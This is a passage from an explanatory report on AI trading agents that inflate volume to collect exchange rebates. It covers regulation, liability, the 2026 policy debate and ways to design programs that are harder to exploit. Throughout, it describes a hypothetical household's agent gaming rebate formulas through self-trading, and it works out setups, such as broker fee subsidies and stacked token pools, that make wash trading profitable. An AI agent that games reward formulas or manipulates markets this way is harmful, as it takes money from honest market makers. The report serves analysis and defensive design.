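The exchange has the most information about Nora's trades, and it wrote the formula that paid for them. US futures exchanges, including those for event contracts, must by law prevent manipulation and prohibit wash trading. They normally file the rules of a new incentive program with the CFTC and certify that the program complies with the law. Since 2021 the CFTC has also required them to apply pre-trade controls to electronic orders to prevent disruptions. That requirement replaced a 2015 plan that would have made many algorithmic traders register and given officials access to their source code. Nora's agent would probably pass these pre-trade controls, because its trades are small, orderly and at the market price, and don't disrupt the market.

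EU law requires the exchanges it regulates to ensure that their fees and rebates do not encourage trading that contributes to market abuse. Under this rule, a regulator could question the $30,000 pool without first establishing what Nora knew. US derivatives law has no equally direct rule about rebates, although the general duty to prevent manipulation might support a similar case.

Many crypto venues that pay large rewards are outside both systems. But the CFTC has penalised a crypto exchange for publishing volume that partly came from software trading with itself. Coinbase ran two trading programs on its own platform between 2015 and 2018, and their orders sometimes matched each other. It published these trades, and price indexes used the data. Coinbase had disclosed that it traded on the platform, but not that it ran more than one program there. In 2021 it paid $6.5 million to settle the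 CFTC's charges, which also covered deliberate wash trades by a former employee.

The charge over the two programs was reckless misreporting, so the CFTC did not have to show that anyone wanted them to trade with each other. The same charge could apply to a venue that keeps publishing inflated volume after its staff have noticed an agent like Nora's. It is less certain to apply if the staff never noticed, or if the trades belonged to customers and the venue reported them accurately as trades.

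Exchanges have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to investigate. In the example, the exchange would lose $12,000 a month in fees and two-thirds of its advertised volume if it investigated. High volume can also help a young exchange raise money. US futures exchanges must have rules to minimise conflicts of interest in their decisions, and some pay an outside body to do part of the surveillance. These measures help with individual cases, but the exchange's business managers still decide what the incentive program pays for.

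The conflict can also arise within one corporate group. Robinhood runs both a broker and a prediction-market exchange, Rothera. If a customer's agent inflated volume on Rothera, companies in the group would owe the duties of both broker and venue, and would earn money in both roles.

An exchange does have a reason to stop fake volume, which can drive away the customers it needs. The genuine makers in the example lose two-thirds of their rebates, so they may complain or leave, and without them the order book is empty. Competitors' complaints helped to end Chen's trades in PJM within days. This pressure works when rewards come out of a shared pool, but it is much weaker when the venue pays them from its own money, because other traders may not notice any loss.

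### Where loss, repayment and penalty fall

If the agent had made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a quote and losing $1,500, the household would bear the loss under terms like Robinhood's. The household might recover some of the money if the broker's own system had failed, but probably not if the agent had chosen badly.

The rebates are harder to sort out. Program rules often let a venue cancel or reclaim rewards for trades without a genuine purpose. If Nora's exchange has such a rule, it can recover the $20,000 without proving that she intended anything. The result depends on what it does next:

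| | Nothing happens | Exchange takes back the rebates and keeps them | Exchange gives them to the other makers | It also refunds the fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and Paul | +$8,000 | −$12,000 | −$12,000 | $0 |
| Other makers | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Exchange | +$12,000 | +$32,000 | +$12,000 | $0 |

The second column shows the worst outcome. The exchange has enforced its rules and gained $32,000 from trades that its program encouraged, while the makers who lost money have received nothing. Refunding the fees as well puts everyone back where they started, which seems fair if Nora knew nothing. If she planned the trades, the exchange would have less reason to refund her fees, but it still shouldn't profit from the trades.

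The other makers would struggle to recover the money themselves. They could sue the exchange for failing to enforce its rules, but they would have to prove that it acted in bad faith, and overlooking the trades is not bad faith. To win a manipulation claim against Nora, they would have to prove intent or recklessness. If there are 40 of these makers, they lost $500 each on average, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. Nobody is clearly liable for their loss, though the exchange could choose to compensate them.

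A penalty depends much more on what Nora knew. If she never looked at the trades, she would probably escape one, and the builder and the model company would be even less likely to face one. The broker or exchange might be penalized for poor supervision, though missing one household is weak evidence that its whole system was inadequate. If Nora noticed the trades and let them continue, she would be the obvious person to penalize. Paul would not be fined, but he could then have to return his share even if he knew nothing, because US courts can recover the proceeds of a violation from someone who has no right to keep them.

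### The debate in 2026

Less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to agents, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats asked SEC chair Paul Atkins about many of these gaps. Their letter of 23 June contained 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors, when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether Congress needed to change the law. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) described the letter as the kind of information request Congress makes before deciding whether new rules are needed, not an accusation.

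The letter is mostly about protecting the agent's owner. Its questions to the SEC cover market manipulation and many agents making the same trades at once, but not rebates or other payments from venues. It also urges the agency to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which the SEC withdrew in 2025. That proposal concerned brokers and advisers whose software might steer investors in ways that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. Nora's agent serves its customer well at other traders' expense, so the proposal would not have helped those traders.

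The SEC has apparently not published a reply. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Experts it cites doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Lawsuits might work for a customer who loses a large sum to a defective agent, but they would do little for 40 makers who each lost $500 and may never find out why.

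CFTC chairman Michael Selig has indicated that the agency may regulate AI in higher-risk uses such as trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The October forum on AI, the first in a series the agency announced in September, had two sessions, one of them about agents. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that the panel would discuss whether the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, and how the agency might apply them.

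CFTC staff had partly answered the first question in December 2024, when they issued an advisory reminding exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that existing requirements still apply when those firms use AI. As the lawyers on LexBlog note, staff did not explain in the advisory how rules that depend on intent would work for an autonomous system. The advisory was also written for regulated firms, and Nora is an ordinary customer. Neither the CFTC nor the SEC appears to have proposed a rule on responsibility for agents' trades since the October forum.

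## Designing programs that are harder to exploit

Nora and Paul's agent made $8,000 because the exchange paid more in rebates per contract than it charged in fees. If the exchange had limited rebates to 90% of the fees on each trade, the agent would have received at most $10,800 for trades that cost $12,000. But the limit would also have left the honest makers with $5,400 a month, instead of the $30,000 they would have shared without the agent. Most protections have a similar drawback, and traders can get around many of them.

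### Keeping rewards below fees

Suppose an exchange charges takers 0.05% and makers 0.01%, and gives each side tokens worth 0.04% of the trade. A trader who sells $100,000 of contracts from one account to another pays $60 in fees and receives $80 in tokens. The fee rates in this example are those for the smallest traders on dYdX, a decentralised exchange for perpetual futures, in its *Rewards, Fees and Parameters*. DerivaDEX hands out tokens in proportion to volume in much the same way, according to its *Trade Mining Parameters*.

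A net-fee floor keeps everything a venue pays out on a trade below the fees it collects from the two sides. dYdX's *Trading Rewards and Rewards Module* lists "self-trading should not be profitable" among its goals, and dYdX's *Trading Rewards* caps rewards at 90% of a trade's net fees. Here, that cap turns the profit into a loss, but a subsidy from elsewhere can restore it:

| One self-trade of $100,000 | Fees the trader pays | Rewards | Result |
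|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for volume, no cap | $60 | $80 | +$20 |
| Rewards capped at 90% of fees | $60 | $54 | −$6 |
| Cap, but a broker pays the taker's fee | $10 | $54 | +$44 |
| Cap, plus a second token pool worth 50 cents per dollar of fees | $60 | $84 | +$24 |

With the broker's subsidy, the exchange still collects $60 in fees and pays out $54 in rewards, so it can't see the problem in its own accounts. Gu's scheme worked similarly. The exchange could fix this by sending the reward to whoever paid the fee. Kalshi's *August 2025 Volume Incentive Program* (2025) went further and excluded anyone trading through a broker, which also shut out honest customers.

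The second pool is dangerous because, at a 90% cap, each dollar of fees costs the trader only 10 cents. A $1 million pool shared in proportion to fees could therefore attract $10 million in fees, or about $16.7 billion of trading, before self-trading became unprofitable. With a 50% cap, the limit would be $3.3 billion. dYdX's *Fee-Free Trading & $1M Rewards* describes a pool of this size and type offered on top of fee rebates, though it does not show that anyone exploited it. A floor works only if it counts every program that pays for the same trade.

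A reward that is always smaller than the fee is effectively a discount. It can't compensate a market maker for the risk of trading with better-informed traders, so a venue with an empty order book needs another way to attract market makers.

### Paying for better quotes

One option is to reward market makers for the liquidity they offer rather than the trades they complete, because self-trading does not increase that reward. *Optimal make-take fees for market making regulation* (2018) treats the exchange's fees as a contract with a market maker, whose pay depends on completed trades. *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets* (Cohen, Drake and colleagues, 2026) instead has the exchange pay the maker for as long as its orders stay on the book, and the exchange can pay more if the maker improves on the best available price.

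In Cohen and colleagues' model, the maker can match the best price or beat it by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows. Beating it attracts more trades but earns less on each. If beating it costs the maker $5 an hour on balance, an extra $6 an hour makes the better price worthwhile. The exchange can choose a different target for each option. Cohen and colleagues tested the method numerically with order-book data from Cboe, a large US options exchange.

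The model has only one market maker, whose orders don't affect the spread set by everyone else, so it can't show whether a maker would use a second account to widen the spread and then collect a reward for narrowing it. The exchange also needs to know the maker's position, but *Optimal incentives in a limit order book* (2021) notes that the exchange sees only the part held on its own platform. Under some contracts, a maker can exploit this to earn more. Recruiting more makers is not a simple solution either, because Baldacci, Possamaï and Rosenbaum (2019), in *Optimal make take fees in a multi market maker environment*, found that an exchange with such contracts does not necessarily benefit from having many makers.

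Paying for quotes favours professional firms, because few ordinary customers can keep orders on both sides of the book all day.

### Caps and extra accounts

Kalshi's 2025 volume program capped each trader's share of a market's reward at half a cent per contract. Without that limit, someone in a quiet market could have earned the whole reward with a few trades. Kalshi also counted only trades at prices between 3 and 97 cents, which excluded the very cheap contracts that wash traders favoured on Polymarket. Two cooperating traders could still have collected up to a cent per contract between them, so the cap made wash trading unprofitable only if their combined fees were at least that high.

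A cap on each person's total reward gives people a reason to open more accounts. If the cap is $50 a month and reaching it costs $30 in fees, every extra account earns $20 a month. Identity checks help if borrowing or buying an identity costs more than the extra account earns, though people who can't or won't provide documents lose access. The cap also cuts payments to large honest traders, who may supply most of the liquidity.

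*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies which payment rules still work when participants can create extra identities for free. It considers public contests in which people or AI agents improve a shared solution, such as a piece of code, and each improvement becomes the new starting point. Ranked prizes do not work under these conditions. Zanolini and Le replayed the prize rules of one $20,000 contest on part of its record and found that one winner could have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two names. This result is hypothetical and is not evidence that anyone cheated.

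If a contest's scores are exact, paying for the progress each step adds removes any gain from splitting a step or using a second name, because the total payment stays the same. The equivalent for trading rewards is a flat rate per contract. By contrast, Binance's Alpha Points favoured many small accounts, and volume tiers favour one large account. But a flat rate does not stop wash trading, because two accounts can create volume by trading with each other, whereas a contestant can't fake an exact score.

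Zanolini and Le prove that when scores are noisy, a rule that pays for real improvements and never charges anyone will also pay something, on average, for useless changes. They propose a fee per attempt at least as large as the average reward for luck. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed errors, so it applies to trading only by analogy. A trading fee plays a similar role when a venue uses volume as a rough measure of liquidity.

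### Averaging the settlement price

The wheat trader who held contracts on 1 million bushels made $38,500 by buying 50,000 bushels just before the close. If the contracts had instead settled at the average of 30 one-minute prices, and the price had fallen back a minute after the purchase, the same purchase would have raised the average by only 0.13 cents a bushel. The trader would have gained $1,333 on the contracts, less than the $1,500 lost on the wheat and fees.

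A more patient trader could still profit by buying about 21,000 bushels in every minute, which would earn roughly $5,200. In general, if a position of *N* units settles at the average of *n* prices, each unit bought raises one of them by *k*, and the fee per unit is *f*, manipulation never pays when

*kN/n ≤ f*

In the example, *kN* is 80 cents and *f* is 1 cent, so the exchange would need at least 80 separate prices. If the price did not fall back between measurements, a single purchase at the start would raise every measured price and averaging would not help. A very large position can also overcome averaging. Bank Nifty options already settled at a 30-minute average when, according to SEBI, Jane Street moved that average.

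The exchange could instead pick one of the 30 minutes at random afterwards and settle at that minute's price. A trader who pushed the price for one minute would have a 1-in-30 chance of getting the full effect, which on average equals getting a thirtieth of it for certain. Honest traders would be worse off because their payout would depend on a single minute's price. Averaging over a window with a random start would reduce that problem and still make a push harder to time.

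Traders must also be unable to influence the random choice. In ECDSA.Fail, one of the contests that Zanolini and Le examined, the test data depended on the submission. Contestants could change a meaningless number in their entry until they got favourable data, and 19 of 400 accepted entries were improvements made this way.

Averaging has a drawback for honest traders who need to hedge against the closing price, because their payout is based on a different number. An alternative is to make the closing price itself more accurate. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) calculates that, for Apple and Alphabet shares, a suitable fee and incentive would cut the typical gap between an auction's price and the efficient price by almost half.

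An exchange can settle event contracts using a source that is harder to tamper with. In a March 2026 advisory, the CFTC asked exchanges to assess how well their sources resist manipulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. For example, a temperature contract could use the median reading from three weather stations to limit the effect of heating one sensor.

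### Paying later

dYdX sends trading rewards immediately after each trade, which leaves no time to investigate. Its earlier launch program distributed $20 million in tokens over about six months. Chaos Labs reviewed trading at the end of each season and disqualified wash traders before payment, as Chaos Labs' *dYdX v4 Launch Incentives* describes.

Delaying rewards works because the trader has already paid the fees. If the venue catches a share *d* of self-trades before paying out, the expected reward falls from *R* to *(1 − d)R*. In the first row of the table, where $60 in fees earns $80 in tokens, catching a quarter of the trades removes the profit. With the broker's subsidy, the venue would have to catch more than 81%, so delay is a poor substitute for fixing the formula.

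A right to reclaim money after payment is weaker than a delay in paying it, particularly on a blockchain, where a trader can move the tokens to another wallet. But a delay also makes honest traders wait for their money, and those who earn a fixed number of tokens risk a fall in the price. They can also lose the whole reward if they are wrongly flagged.

### Precise rules or discretion

A published formula lets honest traders work out what they will earn and limits the venue's ability to favour particular traders. It also lets anyone with suitable software search its exact terms for loopholes, and closing a loophole can take time. According to Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, US derivatives exchanges must file each material change to a program with the CFTC, and each filing starts a new 10-business-day review. An agent that earns $400 a day from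 self-trading could collect $5,600 in those two weeks, unless the exchange suspended the program.

Precise thresholds can also exclude the participants a program is meant to attract. In February 2026, Kalshi offered fee rebates to sportsbooks that hedge their bets, but only on single orders of at least 300,000 contracts (O'Boyle, 2026). A small sportsbook gets no rebate, and one that needs 250,000 contracts has a reason to buy more than it needs.

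Exchanges therefore usually keep some discretion over their incentive programs. CME Group's Rule 195 gives the exchange "sole discretion" to interpret and modify a program's terms and to decide who may take part. The exchange also makes the final decision on calculations and payments, and a participant's only remedy for a claim is to leave the program. Changes must still go through the CFTC's process. Kalshi's 2025 terms are narrower, allowing its chief regulatory officer to remove someone whose participation is "abusive or in any way inconsistent with the purpose of the Program".

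Such clauses cover schemes nobody anticipated, including those in which every trade follows the formula. But an honest trader can't be sure in advance what counts as abusive, and a venue could enforce the clause against a small customer while overlooking a firm that produces much of its volume. Keeping the detection method secret creates a similar problem. Chaos Labs kept the detection formula for dYdX's launch program confidential, according to its *dYdX Chain Launch Incentives Program Wash Trading Detection*. Secrecy makes the test harder to evade, but it also makes a mistaken disqualification harder to challenge.

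On 12 August 2026 CFTC staff published Letter 26-23, an advisory that favours precise terms but creates no new obligations. According to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026), staff advised exchanges to use objective criteria, disclose them, and not reserve the right to make material changes without a filing. Exchanges should also consider what behaviour each reward might encourage and design their surveillance to match. Staff warned against unlimited rebates and programs that guarantee a profit. They also warned against steep volume tiers, which can encourage people to "trade solely to reach volume targets" (quoted in O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are 'Substantially Deficient'*).

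According to Chmiel, staff want exchanges to ensure that brokers pass rewards on to customers. This protects customers from brokers who would keep the money, but it could weaken a net-fee floor. If a broker also pays the customer's fee, the customer receives a reward for a trade that cost them nothing.

The best compromise is probably a precise formula for earning rewards and a narrow power to withhold them. Kalshi's 2024 market-maker terms, for example, excluded trades within one firm from any incentive, even if Kalshi's trading rules allowed them. Kalshi could therefore refuse payment without accusing anyone of misconduct, as long as it knew the accounts belonged to the same firm. A venue that also gave written reasons and let traders appeal to someone outside its business team would have less room for favouritism.

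### Testing a draft with simulated agents

A venue could also use software to look for gaps in a draft incentive program before launch. No exchange appears to have published such a test, but researchers have tried parts of the idea. *Simulating Liquidity* (2024) used a financial technology company's data to simulate a market for fractional ownership, in which new trading conditions can be tested. Zanolini and Le simulated their own payment rule with noisy scores and found that the prize fund ended below zero in 35% to 42% of contests.

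*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games* (Vidler and Kaminka, 2026) compared rewards for learning traders in a simulated bond market. One reward equaled the amount by which a trader's presence raised total volume. This reward produced the most trading when the market allowed partial trades. But the simulation paired traders at random, let each trade once per round and had no prices, so no trader could arrange to trade with itself. Wash trades would also have looked like an improvement, because the study measured success by volume.

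A more useful test would give profit-seeking agents the draft rules and several accounts. The designers could add a second token pool or a broker that pays the taker's fee, fix whatever the agents exploited, and run the test again.

Agents can exploit only what the simulator contains. If a simulator had included the options exchange Gu used, its fees and his Greenwich broker but left out Robinhood, self-trading would have lost money and the program would have looked safe. A test that finds no loophole is also little evidence of what stronger models released later would find, or of how many owners would let their agents exploit a gap. Simulated honest traders are another weak point, because many market models rest on unrealistic assumptions, as *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) notes. A test could therefore find a loophole without reliably estimating how much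 a stricter rule would cost genuine customers.
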